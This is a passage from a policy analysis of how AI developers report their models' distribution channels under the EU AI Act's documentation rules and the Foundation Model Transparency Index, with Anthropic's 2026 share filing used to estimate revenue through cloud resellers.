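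Annex XI sets the minimum contents of the documentation for authorities, and Annex XII sets the minimum information for downstream providers. Both include distribution, as the law firm Crowell & Moring explains in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Published*. The European Commission's *Annex XII* lists "the date of release and methods of distribution" without specifying how much detail to give.

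Suppose the hospital were in Lyon and bought its record-keeping program from a French software company. The model's developer would have to give the software company the Annex XII information, because that company builds the model into its product. The annex would not require the developer to give the hospital anything, because the hospital only uses the finished program.

Open-weight models under a free and open-source licence are exempt from both documentation duties if they meet certain conditions and do not pose what the Act calls systemic risk. No file is therefore required for some of the models whose channels are hardest to trace. This may lose little information, since the developers of such models might not know which hosts to list.

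The European Union amended the AI Act in July 2026 through the Digital Omnibus on AI regulation. The amendments delay the rules for high-risk AI systems but leave Article 53 and Annexes XI, XII and XIII unchanged. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* advises companies that their obligations for general-purpose models still apply.

### What developers write in the form

In July 2025 the Commission published a Code of Practice, which developers can sign to show that they comply with the Act. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Transparency Chapter* (Oliver and Bommasani, 2025) sets out what signatories promise to document. It includes a Model Documentation Form, and signatories can use another layout if they record at least the same information.

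The European Commission's *Model Documentation Form* has two entries on distribution. In the first, which is for authorities, the developer lists the ways people in the EU can get or use the model, such as office software, APIs, programming tools, apps or firmware on particular devices, and open-source repositories. For each, the developer adds a link to information about access, if there is one, and the level of access. "Weights-level access" means that users can obtain the weights, and "black-box access" means that they can only send requests.

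The second entry, for downstream providers, lists how they can obtain the model but omits the links and the level of access. Several other entries also concern channels, and the table shows who receives each one.

| Information in the form | AI Office and national authorities | Downstream providers |
|---|---|---|
| Methods of distribution in the EU, with links and level of access | On request | No |
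| Methods by which downstream providers can obtain the model | No | Yes |
| Date of first release through any channel | On request | Yes |
| Evidence that a copy or service is authentic | On request | No |
| Link to the licence | On request | No |
| Type of licence | No | Yes |
| Acceptable use policy | On request | Yes |
| Earlier models that this one modifies | On request | Yes |

The form calls for distribution methods, not necessarily company names. Anthropic could arguably cover its own API, Bedrock, Google Cloud and Microsoft Foundry with a single entry, "subscription-based access through an API". A regulator could probably identify the separate services from the links, but might still have to ask which company holds a customer's records.

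The developer does not have to rank its channels or report how much use each one gets. Other parts of the form require specific numbers. For example, developers must give the AI Office the model's number of parameters and, if they can estimate it, the energy used in training, both to at least two significant figures. The AI Office could therefore learn how much electricity went into training a model without learning whether Bedrock carries 1% or half of its European traffic. By contrast, the Foundation Model Transparency Index calls for disclosure of the top five channels and the use of each.

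The entry on authenticity could help regulators check copies of open-weight models. A developer can supply a secure hash, a short code that is calculated from a file and changes if anyone alters the file. A regulator who obtained a host's copy of the weights could calculate its hash and compare it with the developer's, but someone who can only query the host could not. A mismatch would not show whether the host had sabotaged the model or merely quantized it, because both change the file.

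Signatories must update the documentation when relevant information changes, and keep old versions for ten years after the model goes on the market. This version history could be more useful than a single list. For instance, when OpenAI's models arrived on Bedrock in April 2026, a regulator comparing versions of a model's file should have been able to see the change. But the change might not have appeared if the file grouped all APIs together.

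The form is only a minimum, and the AI Office can request additional information, possibly including traffic figures, if it needs it for its work under the Act. It must state the legal basis and purpose of each request, and may ask only for the items in the form that are strictly necessary at the time. It can therefore investigate a particular problem, but would have trouble justifying a request for every developer's list just to map the market.

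### Ten thousand business users

The Act gives regulators one reason to count a model's users. It places extra duties on models with systemic risk, which broadly means the most capable models and others with a comparable impact. Their developers must assess and reduce large-scale risks and report serious incidents. The Commission can designate a model as having systemic risk using the criteria in Annex XIII, which include its number of users.

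One criterion is whether the model has a high impact on the EU market because of its reach. The European Commission presumes that it does once the model is available to at least 10,000 registered business users established in the EU. The number of registered end users is a separate criterion. The Commission's *Recital 111* calls for an overall assessment that also considers factors such as the model's training data, its autonomy and the tools it can use, so reaching 10,000 business users does not automatically make a model a systemic-risk model.

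Even this simple threshold is hard to apply when a model is distributed through several channels. Suppose a model has 4,000 European business customers on its developer's API, 5,000 on one cloud and 3,000 on another. The total is 12,000, but no single company's records show more than 5,000. If 2,500 of the businesses have accounts on two of the three channels, the model has only 9,500 different customers and falls below the threshold. The Commission would need customer lists that it could match, or at least a good estimate of the overlap.

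The meaning of "available" is also unclear. A cloud company might have 50,000 business customers in the EU who could switch on a model in its marketplace, but only 2,000 who have done so. A literal reading of the criterion might count all 50,000. Almost any model in a large marketplace would then pass the threshold easily, even if few customers used it.

In *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk*, Röttger, Hovy and colleagues (2025) proposed a way to measure reach, which they define as the number of people who interact directly with a model, for example by typing a prompt. Reading an AI-written article doesn't count, because if it did, nearly every internet user would be within reach of every major model. They wrote the study for the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's science service, but it does not represent the Commission's position.

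The researchers worry that a widely used model can gradually influence what a whole society believes. A chatbot that slightly favours one side of a political question may have little effect on one person but a larger one across millions. Even a model that is far from the most capable can do this. The researchers think such harm is less severe than the catastrophes people fear from advanced models, but almost certainly happening already.

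They considered and rejected several public measures of reach, including Hugging Face downloads, social media mentions and Google searches. These can show that a model is popular, but not how many people in the EU use it in a given month. Surveys are also limited because the Act applies to particular models, and most users don't know which model is answering them, even if they know that they use ChatGPT.

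Under the proposal, each company that offers a model through an app or an API, including developers, cloud companies and independent hosts, would report its number of monthly users to the enforcement authority. It would count only users who sent more than a set number of requests, and would count people without accounts by their internet addresses. The authority would then add up the reported users for each model.

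Reports from apps are essential because one API account can serve many people. If the French software company has one account on Bedrock and 3,000 doctors use its program, AWS counts one user. The software company would report the 3,000 doctors, bringing the total to 3,001, so the extra account makes almost no difference. But if 1,000 of those doctors also used the same model in the developer's chat app, they would be counted twice and the total would rise to 4,001. Röttger and colleagues expect double counting to have a negligible effect overall, which may be too optimistic for a model that people use both at work and at home.

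The proposal could also miss people because it would exempt small companies, those without many users, from reporting. Suppose the threshold were 10,000 users, and 1,000 apps had 3,000 users each. Those 3 million people would appear in the figures as about 1,000 API accounts. A lower threshold would count more of them but create paperwork for more companies.

The researchers also acknowledge that a test based only on reach would impose duties on developers of widely used but weaker models, and could distract regulators from the most dangerous ones. They add that the authority would need expertise in social effects such as bias as well as in security. They do not settle whether the Act allows the Commission to demand these reports.

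According to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, Article 91 lets the Commission request documents and information from providers of general-purpose models. The question of who counts as a provider matters most for resellers. AWS is a provider of Amazon's own models, but its status is much less clear when it resells Claude through Bedrock. If AWS isn't a provider in that case, the AI Office would have to use Article 91 to ask Anthropic for Bedrock's figures, and Anthropic could supply only what AWS had shared.

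### Who signed the Code

By September 2026, the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21 signatories to the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, so it must show in another way that it meets the transparency rules.

Meta, DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI, which have all released open-weight models, are not on the list of signatories to the Code. The Act still requires them to document their models' methods of distribution unless an exemption applies, but they have not promised to give the detail in the form.

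The three large cloud companies signed the Code, but it applies to each only as the provider of its own models. Microsoft's signature commits it to documenting how its own models are distributed, but not to reporting how much Claude it sells through Foundry.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The AI Office gained its enforcement powers over general-purpose models on 2 August 2026. It can request documents, test models, order corrections and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026).

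The AI Office sent its first requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Borak (2026) reported in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* that more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia received them. The AI Office titled the document "Simple request for information", but Mondaq warns that a developer can be fined for ignoring a request or giving a misleading answer.

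One set of questions was about security, independent evaluations and how developers monitor models already on the market. Another, about copyright, went to companies that had not published a summary of their training data. The list of distribution methods does not appear in any of these three accounts. The questions about monitoring are the most closely related to it, because a full answer would depend on the channel. For instance, Anthropic can review flagged prompts itself on Microsoft Foundry, but has to rely on AWS on Bedrock.

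The channel can also determine which regulator supervises an AI system. Under the July 2026 amendments, the AI Office alone supervises a system if the same company or group developed both the system and its underlying model, with exceptions such as certain products that have their own EU safety rules. It also supervises AI systems that are part of a very large online platform or search engine. ChatGPT meets the first condition, and its search service meets the second. French authorities would normally supervise the French software company's program, even if it used the same OpenAI model.

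For the systems it supervises, the AI Office can enter a company's premises in the EU, examine its records and question its staff. It can also order the company to keep data that an investigation needs, which is important for logs because many companies delete them after about 30 days. If a doctor received dangerous advice from ChatGPT, the AI Office could tell OpenAI to preserve whatever records it still had. If the same advice came from the record-keeping program, the French authorities would have to approach the software company, and perhaps its model supplier too.

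In extreme cases, the Commission can also restrict, withdraw or recall a model. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier pointed this out on 11 September, when a journalist asked about incidents involving OpenAI's agents. This is the clearest practical use for a list of channels, because a regulator would need to know every service that offered a model in order to withdraw it. But when journalists asked which versions of the models were available in the EU, the Commission declined to comment.

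### The case for a confidential file

A developer has more reason to be candid with a regulator that will keep its answers private. Anthropic and AWS might object to publishing how many European companies buy Claude through Bedrock, because competitors could use the figure to set prices or pursue those customers. Under Article 78 of the Act, authorities that receive the documentation must respect trade secrets and protect it from hackers. Developers submit documents confidentially through the European Commission's EU SEND platform.

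Fines give developers a further reason to answer regulators accurately, one that usually doesn't apply to voluntary public statements. The US Federal Trade Commission's report on the cloud partnerships drew on confidential documents and shows how valuable such access can be.

However, the argument applies much more to volumes and contract terms than to the form's list of distribution methods. Most developers advertise their channels so customers can find them. Anyone can read on AWS's website that Bedrock sells Claude. The sensitive facts are how much Claude Bedrock sells and on what terms, and the form does not cover either.

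A confidential entry could be useful for less well-known channels. For example, press accounts disagree about whether Apple's new Siri runs a version of Google's Gemini. If it does, and Apple offers it in the EU, Google's documentation for that model should include access through Apple's devices. The AI Office could then find out without making Apple and Google publish their contract, though everyone else would still have only the conflicting accounts.

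Secrecy also makes mistakes harder to find. If a developer left a reseller off a public list, that reseller's customers could notice immediately, but the AI Office might miss the same omission in a confidential file, especially if it never requested the file. Downstream providers can't easily check the authorities' list because they receive a different one that covers only the routes open to them.

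The Commission has set up two ways for people outside the AI Office to raise such problems. A developer's employees and contractors can use an anonymous whistleblower tool to report, for example, that the file is incomplete. Downstream providers can complain if a developer doesn't give them the information it owes them. Signatories have promised to answer downstream providers' requests for additional information within 14 days, except in unusual circumstances, so a provider would know fairly soon if it had grounds for a complaint.

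The hospital has fewer options. The Commission's general complaints tool does not cover developers' duties for general-purpose models, according to Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026). If the hospital suspected a developer had concealed a channel, it could ask its software supplier to complain, but the supplier might be reluctant to accuse a company whose model it depends on.

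Researchers and competitors have no access to the documentation, so a researcher could not use it to study whether European hospitals depend on one cloud company, nor could a small host see which channels a rival had. The Code only encourages signatories to consider whether they can publish some or all of the information. Signatories could publish the names of their channels and give the AI Office the traffic figures in confidence, which would protect most of the trade secrets while letting customers correct the list.

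## 2023 to 2025: the Foundation Model Transparency Index asks for the top five

Researchers from Stanford, Princeton, MIT and Berkeley run the Foundation Model Transparency Index. They ask AI companies for 100 pieces of information about a leading model, including its main distribution channels. Companies take part voluntarily. The researchers publish the answers with a score, whereas the EU's documentation form goes to regulators in confidence.

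### How the Index works

A company gets one point or none for each of the 100 questions, called indicators. The score covers the company's flagship model, which is identified by the resources that went into it, its capabilities and its effect on society. Wan and colleagues divided the 2025 questions into three groups: 34 on what goes into a model, such as data and computing power; 30 on the model and its release; and 36 on what happens afterwards. The question about top distribution channels is in the second group, while most of the questions about usage are in the third.

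For the first edition, in October 2023, the researchers collected public information about 10 companies and let them dispute their scores. The average score was 37 out of 100. In 2024 the researchers asked companies to write their own reports, so a company could earn points by publishing information for the first time. Fourteen companies submitted reports, and the average rose to 58.

The share of contacted companies that agreed to submit a report then fell from 74% in 2024 to 30% in 2025, according to *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*. Seven companies agreed in 2025: IBM, Writer, AI21 Labs, Google, Amazon, OpenAI and Meta (Stanford CRFM, 2025). The researchers wrote the reports for Alibaba, Anthropic, DeepSeek, Midjourney, Mistral and xAI themselves from public documents, and used an AI agent to search for anything they had missed. Apple and Microsoft were among the companies that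 declined. Both control important channels for other companies' models, but the Index would have scored them only as developers of their own.

Two researchers separately scored each of the 1,300 answers, agreed on 89.4% of them, and settled the rest by discussion. Companies could then correct or add to their disclosures, which raised the average score by almost 10 points. A score therefore partly reflects how much effort a company put into the process, and a zero can mean nobody at the company answered the question properly.

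The researchers disclose several ties to the companies and rules they write about. Rishi Bommasani, who leads the Index, was one of the 13 experts who wrote the EU's Code of Practice, so the Index and the Code are not independent judgements about what companies should document. Percy Liang, another of the researchers, co-founded the model host Together AI. The Stanford centre that houses the Index has partnerships with Google and IBM, and IBM received the highest score. The researchers say these partnerships did not affect the scoring. Readers can partly check this, because each published report gives the company's answer next to the reason for its score.

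### From every channel to the top five

In 2023 and 2024, the researchers asked developers to disclose all of a model's distribution channels. For 2025, they left only nine of the Index's 100 questions unchanged.

Wan and colleagues explain that companies had disclosed nothing on several topics. After talking to the companies, the researchers decided to ask for the largest items instead of every item. For example, they now ask for the five largest sources of each type of training data and the five largest distribution channels. This created the new difficulty of deciding which items are the largest. The researchers were lenient about the method because they mainly wanted to identify the most important items.

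The limit of five matters little for a closed model such as Claude 4, which had four channels in its 2025 report. But if 40 hosts carried similar shares of a popular open-weight model's traffic, a list of five would leave out most of it. However, the developer might be unable to list all 40.

Stanford CRFM publishes the full rule with each company's report. API providers and distributors of weights both count as channels, and in practice the scorers also accept chat apps. The developer chooses how to measure and rank its channels, and should describe the measure it used.

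A developer that ranks API providers and distributors separately must name five channels in total, if the model has that many. It chooses how to split the five between the two rankings, so it could name a second download site instead of its fourth-largest API provider, even if far more people used the API provider.

The boundary between a channel and a product is also unclear. The hospital's record-keeping program lets doctors query a model, so it could count as a channel. The Index has separate questions about the top five products the developer has built on its model and the top five that other companies have built. ChatGPT could count as either a channel or a product.

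### One developer, three rankings

The choice of measure matters even when a developer has only three channels. The table shows a hypothetical developer with a chat app that most people use for free, its own API, and a cloud marketplace.

| Channel | Users or customer accounts | Requests per month | Customers' spending per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat app | 40 million | 1.2 billion | $20 million |
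| Developer's API | 200,000 | 3 billion | $60 million |
| Cloud marketplace | 30,000 | 1.5 billion | $70 million |

The chat app ranks first by users, followed by the API and the marketplace. The API ranks first by requests, followed by the marketplace and the app, because software can send requests all day. The average API customer sends 15,000 requests a month, while the average app user sends 30. The marketplace ranks first by spending, perhaps because its customers submit long documents that cost more to process.

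All three rankings would satisfy the rule if the developer stated which measure it used. "Revenue" also needs a definition. If the marketplace keeps a 20% channel fee, the developer receives $56 million of the $70 million that customers spend there. That is less than the $60 million from its own API, so the API would rank first by the developer's revenue.

The choice of measure can also determine which channels appear on the list. Suppose the developer had six channels, and one was a messaging service on which 5 million people used the model for free. It would rank second by users but last by revenue, so a top five ranked by revenue would omit it. A developer could therefore hide a channel by choosing a measure that leaves it out of the top five. The researchers could make this harder by asking developers to rank their channels by two measures, such as requests and revenue.

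### What companies disclosed

The 13 companies averaged 40.69 points in 2025. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI Is on the Decline* (2025) describes three clusters, with the top performers scoring around 75 and the middle group around 35. IBM scored 95, the highest in the Index's history, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14.

Both the questions and the companies changed after the 2024 edition, so the fall from that year's score of 58 does not measure how much less companies disclosed. Seven of the nine companies in both editions scored lower, but they also faced stricter questions. Cases where a company stopped publishing a particular fact are better evidence of a decline. OpenAI, for example, named Microsoft Azure as its computing supplier in 2024 and gave no answer in 2025.

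Companies earned 69% of the points for the eight questions about release and 25% of the points for the five about usage data. The release score is less impressive than it looks because every company earned the points for two of the eight questions, those on publishing terms of use and a log of changes to the model. Companies have their own reasons to publish both, since terms of use can help them in court and a change log helps their customers.

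Wan and colleagues report that nine developers disclosed a roadmap for future models and their top distribution channels. Anthropic earned the point for channels but not the one for a roadmap, so the two points didn't go to exactly the same companies. Their sentence most naturally means that nine companies earned each point, and the paper's other totals fit this reading. Seven of the 30 questions about the model were each satisfied by at least nine companies. The text identifies six of these, including roadmaps, and channels are the most likely seventh.

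The table compares four of the published reports.

| Company and model | Channels named in answer to the question | Ranking | Point for channels |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM, Granite 3.3 | watsonx.ai and Replicate; Hugging Face, Ollama and LM Studio | By tokens for the first two, by downloads for the other three | Yes |
| Google, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini app, Google AI Studio and Vertex AI | None | Yes |
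| Anthropic, Claude 4 | Claude.ai, Anthropic's API, Amazon Bedrock and Google's Vertex AI | None | Yes |
| OpenAI, o3 | None | None | No |

IBM followed the rule closely. Stanford CRFM's *IBM Transparency Report* gives one list "By tokens consumed" and another "By number of downloads". The first contains watsonx.ai, IBM's own service, and Replicate, an independent host. The second contains Hugging Face and two programs for running models on a personal computer, Ollama and LM Studio. Someone who looked only at watsonx.ai would not learn that these programs were important channels for Granite.

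Google refused to rank its channels. According to Stanford CRFM's *Google Transparency Report*, the company said it was listing them alphabetically and that they had "very different and therefore not comparable audience sizes", giving a consumer app and business customers as examples. The scorers still gave Google the point. This is reasonable if Gemini 2.5 Pro really had only three channels, since a top five would then include all of them. But an alphabetical list doesn't show whether most requests came from the app or from businesses.

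Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report* quotes pages from Anthropic's website that say where customers can use Claude. The researchers gathered these pages themselves because Anthropic had not submitted a report. The pages name four channels, but the scorers' note mentions only three, and neither gives a measure.

OpenAI submitted a report but answered "Not disclosed" to the question about channels and scored zero on it. Elsewhere in the report, it earned a point for describing the staged release of its o-series models to ChatGPT subscribers and through its API. It earned another for naming ChatGPT and its research tool, Deep Research, as its own products that used o3. These answers reveal two of o3's channels but don't mention Microsoft, which was then OpenAI's only large reseller.

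OpenAI might well have earned the point if the researchers had compiled its entry from its website, as they did for Anthropic. It scored zero because it would not give a list when asked, which does not mean its channels were secret. Anthropic's availability notice earned the same score as IBM's detailed ranking, so the point requires little.

### Questions that build on the list

Several other questions in the Index apply to each of the top five channels. One covers quantization, because a channel may serve a compressed version of the model. IBM reported that watsonx.ai and Replicate served Granite at 16-bit precision, while Ollama compressed it to 4 bits by default and LM Studio offered versions from 3 to 8 bits. A company that tested Granite on watsonx.ai and then installed it through Ollama could therefore get different answers, even if it changed no settings.

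Google and OpenAI did not disclose the precision of their models, and the information is listed as proprietary in Anthropic's entry. Customers need the developer or reseller to disclose it because outsiders can't check a closed model against its weights.

Developers can earn another point by naming the top five channels from which they receive usage data. The Index defines this as data that a channel collects and shares only with the developer, although the developer may then pass it on. Anthropic earned the point by listing its four channels and stating that there were no others. Its answer does not describe what each channel shares, so it does not show the difference that would matter most to an investigator, which is that Anthropic can see far more of what happens on its own API than on Bedrock.

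The Index also gives developers a point for disclosing how many queries each of their top five channels handles in a month. Wan and colleagues found that no company gave detailed figures for its flagship model, but IBM and Writer still earned the point. Since 2025, the researchers have generally awarded points to developers that explain that another company holds the information, and IBM said it had no data on customers' use of Granite through any channel.

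IBM owns watsonx.ai, but said that under its own terms it could not access data on customers' use of the platform. It still ranked watsonx.ai above Replicate by tokens consumed, and told the researchers that most use of Granite on watsonx.ai was in the United States. IBM may have had rough totals from billing or been estimating. The published report does not include IBM's method for the ranking.

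Google's answer contained much more information than IBM's but scored zero. Google reported that it was processing over 480 trillion tokens a month across its products and APIs, that the Gemini app had over 400 million monthly users, and that use of Gemini on Vertex AI had grown 40-fold. The scorers wanted the same measure for every product, and they were right that nobody could calculate a channel's share from a mix of token counts, user counts and growth rates. But a reader comparing the two scores would wrongly conclude that IBM had revealed more about how much people used its model.

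The Foundation Model Transparency Index also asks what share of usage comes from consumers and what share from businesses, including governments. A developer can calculate this by queries or by revenue, but only for channels from which it has usage data. If everyone on the chat app in the invented example is a consumer and all the other customers are businesses, consumers account for 21% of requests and 13% of spending. If the marketplace shared no usage data, the developer would have to leave it out, and the consumer share of the remaining requests would rise to 29%. Readers could interpret that number only if the developer named the missing channel.

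### The case for publishing the list

Wan and colleagues base their questions about distribution on research into AI supply chains, the networks of companies that help to build and deliver an AI system. They cite works including *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains* (2023), by Jennifer Cobbe, Michael Veale and Jatinder Singh. When several companies contribute to a service, someone who suffers harm may not know which of them caused it.

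Suppose the hospital's record-keeping program misses a dangerous combination of drugs. The model may have made the mistake, the host may have compressed the model too heavily, a cloud company's filter may have removed part of the answer, or the program may have given the model bad instructions. The hospital sees only the program. If the developer had published its main channels and the model's precision on each, a researcher could send the same question through several of them. If only one got it wrong, the fault would probably lie with that channel rather than the model.

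Published volumes would also show where many organisations depend on the same company. A health ministry might want to know whether most of the country's medical software reaches a model through one cloud, because a failure there could affect many hospitals at once. National figures for a whole model would only partly answer this, but the ministry could use them to decide where to start its inquiries.

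Companies often reply that the information is commercially sensitive. Anthropic describes information as proprietary in its entries for 27 of the 100 questions, and Google cites business confidentiality when it declines to give figures for its products. As with the EU's form, this is a much better reason to withhold volumes than names. The invented developer gets 47% of its customers' spending through the marketplace. The cloud company knows its own sales but not the developer's total, so publishing the share would show the cloud company how much the developer depends on the deal, and it could then demand a larger fee.

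The developer could reduce this risk by publishing a range, such as "between a quarter and a half", or by waiting a year to publish the figure. Customers and researchers would still learn that the marketplace was a major channel. The developer may eventually have to disclose this dependence anyway, because companies that sell shares to the public must explain it to investors, as Anthropic did in its 2026 prospectus.

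Security is a better reason to withhold answers to some of the Index's other questions than to withhold a list of channels. Google warned that figures for training compute, combined with other technical details, could help people reverse-engineer its models. A list of channels contains no such details, and attackers can already learn where to buy access from public sales pages. Google said it did not rank its channels because they were difficult to compare. Eight of the 13 companies, including Google and Anthropic, also described how they protect their weights from theft, which seems a more sensitive subject. There may be good reasons to conceal a particular government deployment, but the Index already lets developers omit government contracts whose existence they have promised to keep secret.

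A list of channel names may not be worth much, because the names are easy to find. The researchers assembled Anthropic's entry from public pages, for example. But a sales page shows only that one channel exists, so those pages could not establish that the list was complete. Anthropic's statement that Claude 4 had no other channels gives customers and journalists a claim to check. IBM's ranking also gave readers information they would have struggled to find themselves, while Google's unranked list added very little.

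Even a complete list soon goes out of date. Microsoft added Claude to its cloud shortly before the Index came out in December 2025, so anyone who used Anthropic's entry as a general guide to where Claude was available would already have missed a major reseller. An annual index can't record such changes as they happen, but developers could publish a dated list on their own websites and update it when they add or remove a channel.

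Developers can also object that they don't have the data, which is often true for open-weight models and can be true for cloud marketplaces. The Index gives these developers a point if they explain what data they lack and who has it. This helps regulators and researchers find the data, and it avoids penalizing a company for respecting its customers' privacy.

The drawback is that a developer can earn the point by making sure it doesn't have the figure. IBM wrote the terms that keep it from seeing how customers use watsonx.ai, and those terms helped it earn points on usage. A developer that runs its own service could collect monthly totals without reading customers' data or revealing anyone's prompts. The researchers could keep rewarding candour but show "explained why it has no figure" separately from "gave a figure", so that readers can see that a high score on usage can come without any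 usage numbers.

Wan and colleagues expect scores on training data to improve from the 2026 edition onwards, because the EU's AI Act requires developers to publish a summary of the data they used. The Act does not require a similar summary of their distribution channels.

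## 2025 to 2026: usage studies and share filings reveal part of the picture

In 2025 no company gave the Foundation Model Transparency Index detailed figures for how much each channel was used. Developers publish studies of what people do with their models, and a developer that wants to sell shares to the public must tell investors where its revenue comes from. The studies mostly describe the developer's own channels. The share filings also cover resellers, but they report revenue rather than the number of requests.

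### What the usage studies cover

Partnership on AI, a non-profit that brings together AI companies, universities and campaign groups, found in 2026 that providers can track how people use the services they host themselves. This helps explain why usage studies concentrate on direct channels, where the developer holds the records.

OpenAI researchers and the Harvard economist David Deming published a study of ChatGPT in September 2025, based on more than a million conversations from May 2024 to June 2025. AI models sorted the messages by subject and purpose, so the researchers did not read them. By July 2025, about 700 million people were using ChatGPT each week and sending around 18 billion messages. The share of messages unrelated to work rose from 53% in June 2024 to 73% a year later. Only 4.2% of messages were about programming.

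The sample came from free and paid consumer ChatGPT accounts. It left out accounts that employers and universities buy, use of OpenAI's API, and use of OpenAI's models sold through Microsoft. The programming figure is therefore a poor measure of how much people use those models for programming overall, because many programmers reach them through coding tools that call the API. The researchers also excluded people who said they were under 18 and people who had opted out of letting OpenAI train on their conversations.

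OpenAI covered part of this gap in December 2025 with a report on its business customers. It combined usage records with a survey of 9,000 workers at almost 100 companies. Weekly messages on ChatGPT Enterprise, the version for large organisations, had grown about eightfold in a year, and users estimated that it saved them 40 to 60 minutes a day. But readers can't work out from these figures how large the channel is, or whether businesses sent more requests to OpenAI's models through OpenAI or through Microsoft.

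Anthropic compared two of its channels in the September 2025 edition of its Economic Index, a series of reports on how people use Claude. It took a million conversations from its chat app and a million exchanges from its own API, all from that August, and used software to group them by task. Customers handed over the task instead of working through it with Claude in 77% of the API exchanges and about half of the app conversations. Computing and mathematics made up 44% of API use and 36% of app use.

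These differences are a good reason not to treat one channel as typical of the others. Anthropic took samples of the same size from the app and the API, regardless of how much traffic each carried, so averaging the two results would not show how Claude is used overall. The study also left out Claude on Amazon Bedrock and Google Cloud, where Anthropic did not hold the customers' prompts.

### Anthropic's sales through the clouds

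Anthropic's share filing gives some idea of how large that omission was. The company submitted its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates share sales, on 26 October 2026. The filing contains a prospectus, which a company must publish before selling shares to the public (Hindustan Times, *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books*). The shares began trading in November at $111.50, 34% above the offer price, which briefly valued Anthropic at more than $2 trillion (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut*).

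Reuters reported the share of Anthropic's revenue that came through cloud companies in each period up to 2025, using a confidential draft of the filing. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic grows more reliant on Google, Amazon, Microsoft* gives the 2026 share from the public filing. The table combines these shares with the revenue totals from Rijo (2026), *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue*. The last two columns are calculated from the others, except for the 2025 cloud sales, which Reuters reported.

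| Period | Total revenue | Share through clouds | Sales through clouds | All other sales |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $41 million | 11% | $4.5 million | $36.5 million |
| 2024 | $386 million | 32% | $124 million | $262 million |
| 2025 | $4.585 billion | 47% | $2.16 billion | $2.43 billion |
| January to June 2026 | $16.286 billion | 48% | $7.8 billion | $8.5 billion |

The figures up to 2025 cover Amazon and Google. The 2026 figure also includes Microsoft, which began reselling Claude in November 2025.

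Most of the shift towards the clouds had happened by the end of 2025. In the first half of 2026, cloud sales were 3.6 times as high as in the whole of 2025. Other sales grew almost as fast, so the clouds' share rose by only one percentage point, even though a third large company had started to sell Claude.

Anthropic's revenue for July to September 2026 was $16.96 billion, according to *Anthropic revised S-1*, Financial Express' account of the amended filing Anthropic submitted on 2 November. If cloud providers still accounted for 48% of revenue, they brought in about $8.1 billion, more than in the previous six months.

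### A partial ranking

Reuters and Hindustan Times give only combined figures for the clouds, so readers cannot tell how much Claude each cloud sold. The 2025 figures are still enough for a partial ranking.

Amazon and Google together sold $2.16 billion of Claude, so the larger seller sold at least $1.08 billion. That company was a bigger source of revenue than all Claude subscriptions combined, which Reuters reports brought in $789 million.

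Customers who paid for Claude by usage accounted for the other $3.8 billion or so of revenue. If all the cloud sales were usage-based, Anthropic sold about $1.64 billion of metered access itself, mostly through its API. The larger cloud would have exceeded that only if it made more than about three-quarters of all cloud sales. So either Anthropic's own metered service or one of the clouds ranked first by revenue, and subscriptions ranked third at best. The chat app may well have ranked first by number of users.

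Anthropic's entry in the 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index revealed less than this, because it named the channels without ranking them.

A single customer could also shift the clouds' share of revenue by changing channels. Two unnamed customers each accounted for 12% of Anthropic's 2025 revenue, or about $550 million. US accounting rules require companies to disclose the revenue from any customer that accounts for at least 10% of the total, but not to name the customer. If one of these two bought through a cloud and then moved to Anthropic's API, the clouds' share would fall from 47% to 35% even if Claude usage stayed the same. Such a customer might also be a downstream provider with many thousands of users of its own.

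Anthropic also relies on cloud providers to collect payments from customers. At the end of 2025, customers owed Anthropic $909 million, and outside companies, including the cloud providers, were responsible for collecting 60% of it, up from 42% a year earlier. Anthropic warned investors that a dispute or delay could leave it short of cash, even though its contracts are directly with the customers.

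### How much the clouds keep

Reuters calculated that Anthropic paid the cloud companies about $351 million in distribution fees in 2025, or about 16 cents for every dollar of Claude they sold.

The rate appears to have been much higher in 2026. Hindustan Times reports that Anthropic's fees to channel partners rose by $2.7 billion between the first half of 2025 and the first half of 2026. Anthropic's total spending on sales, marketing and partnerships was $120 million in the earlier period, so its partner fees in the first half of 2026 were between about $2.7 billion and $2.8 billion. If all of that went to the three clouds, they kept about 35 cents of each dollar.

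Some of the money may have gone to other companies, because the channel partners may not be limited to the clouds. If the clouds had still charged 16 cents per dollar, they would have received about $1.3 billion, leaving roughly $1.5 billion for the other partners. That would be a surprisingly large sum for partners that get so little attention in accounts of Anthropic's business.

The clouds may also have raised their fees, or customers may have moved to cloud services with higher fees. The two figures may also count different things. The $351 million is Reuters' own estimate for 2025 and may leave out some payments that Anthropic included in the 2026 increase. The reported figures aren't enough to determine which explanation is right, so neither 16 nor 35 cents is a safe estimate of what a particular cloud charges.

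Partner fees of $2.7 billion were about 17% of Anthropic's total revenue for the half-year. The comparable figure for 2025 is less than 8%, not 16%, because the 16% excludes Anthropic's direct sales from the revenue. Dividing Anthropic's full $3.2 billion of sales, marketing and partnership costs by its cloud sales gives 41%, which overstates the share of those sales paid to partners because the costs include marketing.

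### Gross and net revenue

When a customer buys access through a cloud company, the developer can count the full payment as revenue and the cloud company's fee as an expense (gross reporting), or count only what is left after the fee as revenue (net reporting).

The table shows a $100 sale with a $16 fee and an assumed $15 cost of running the model. The $15 is based on Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, which reports that Anthropic had about 85 cents of each dollar left after the cost of serving customers in the first half of 2026.

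| | Gross | Net |
|---|---|---|
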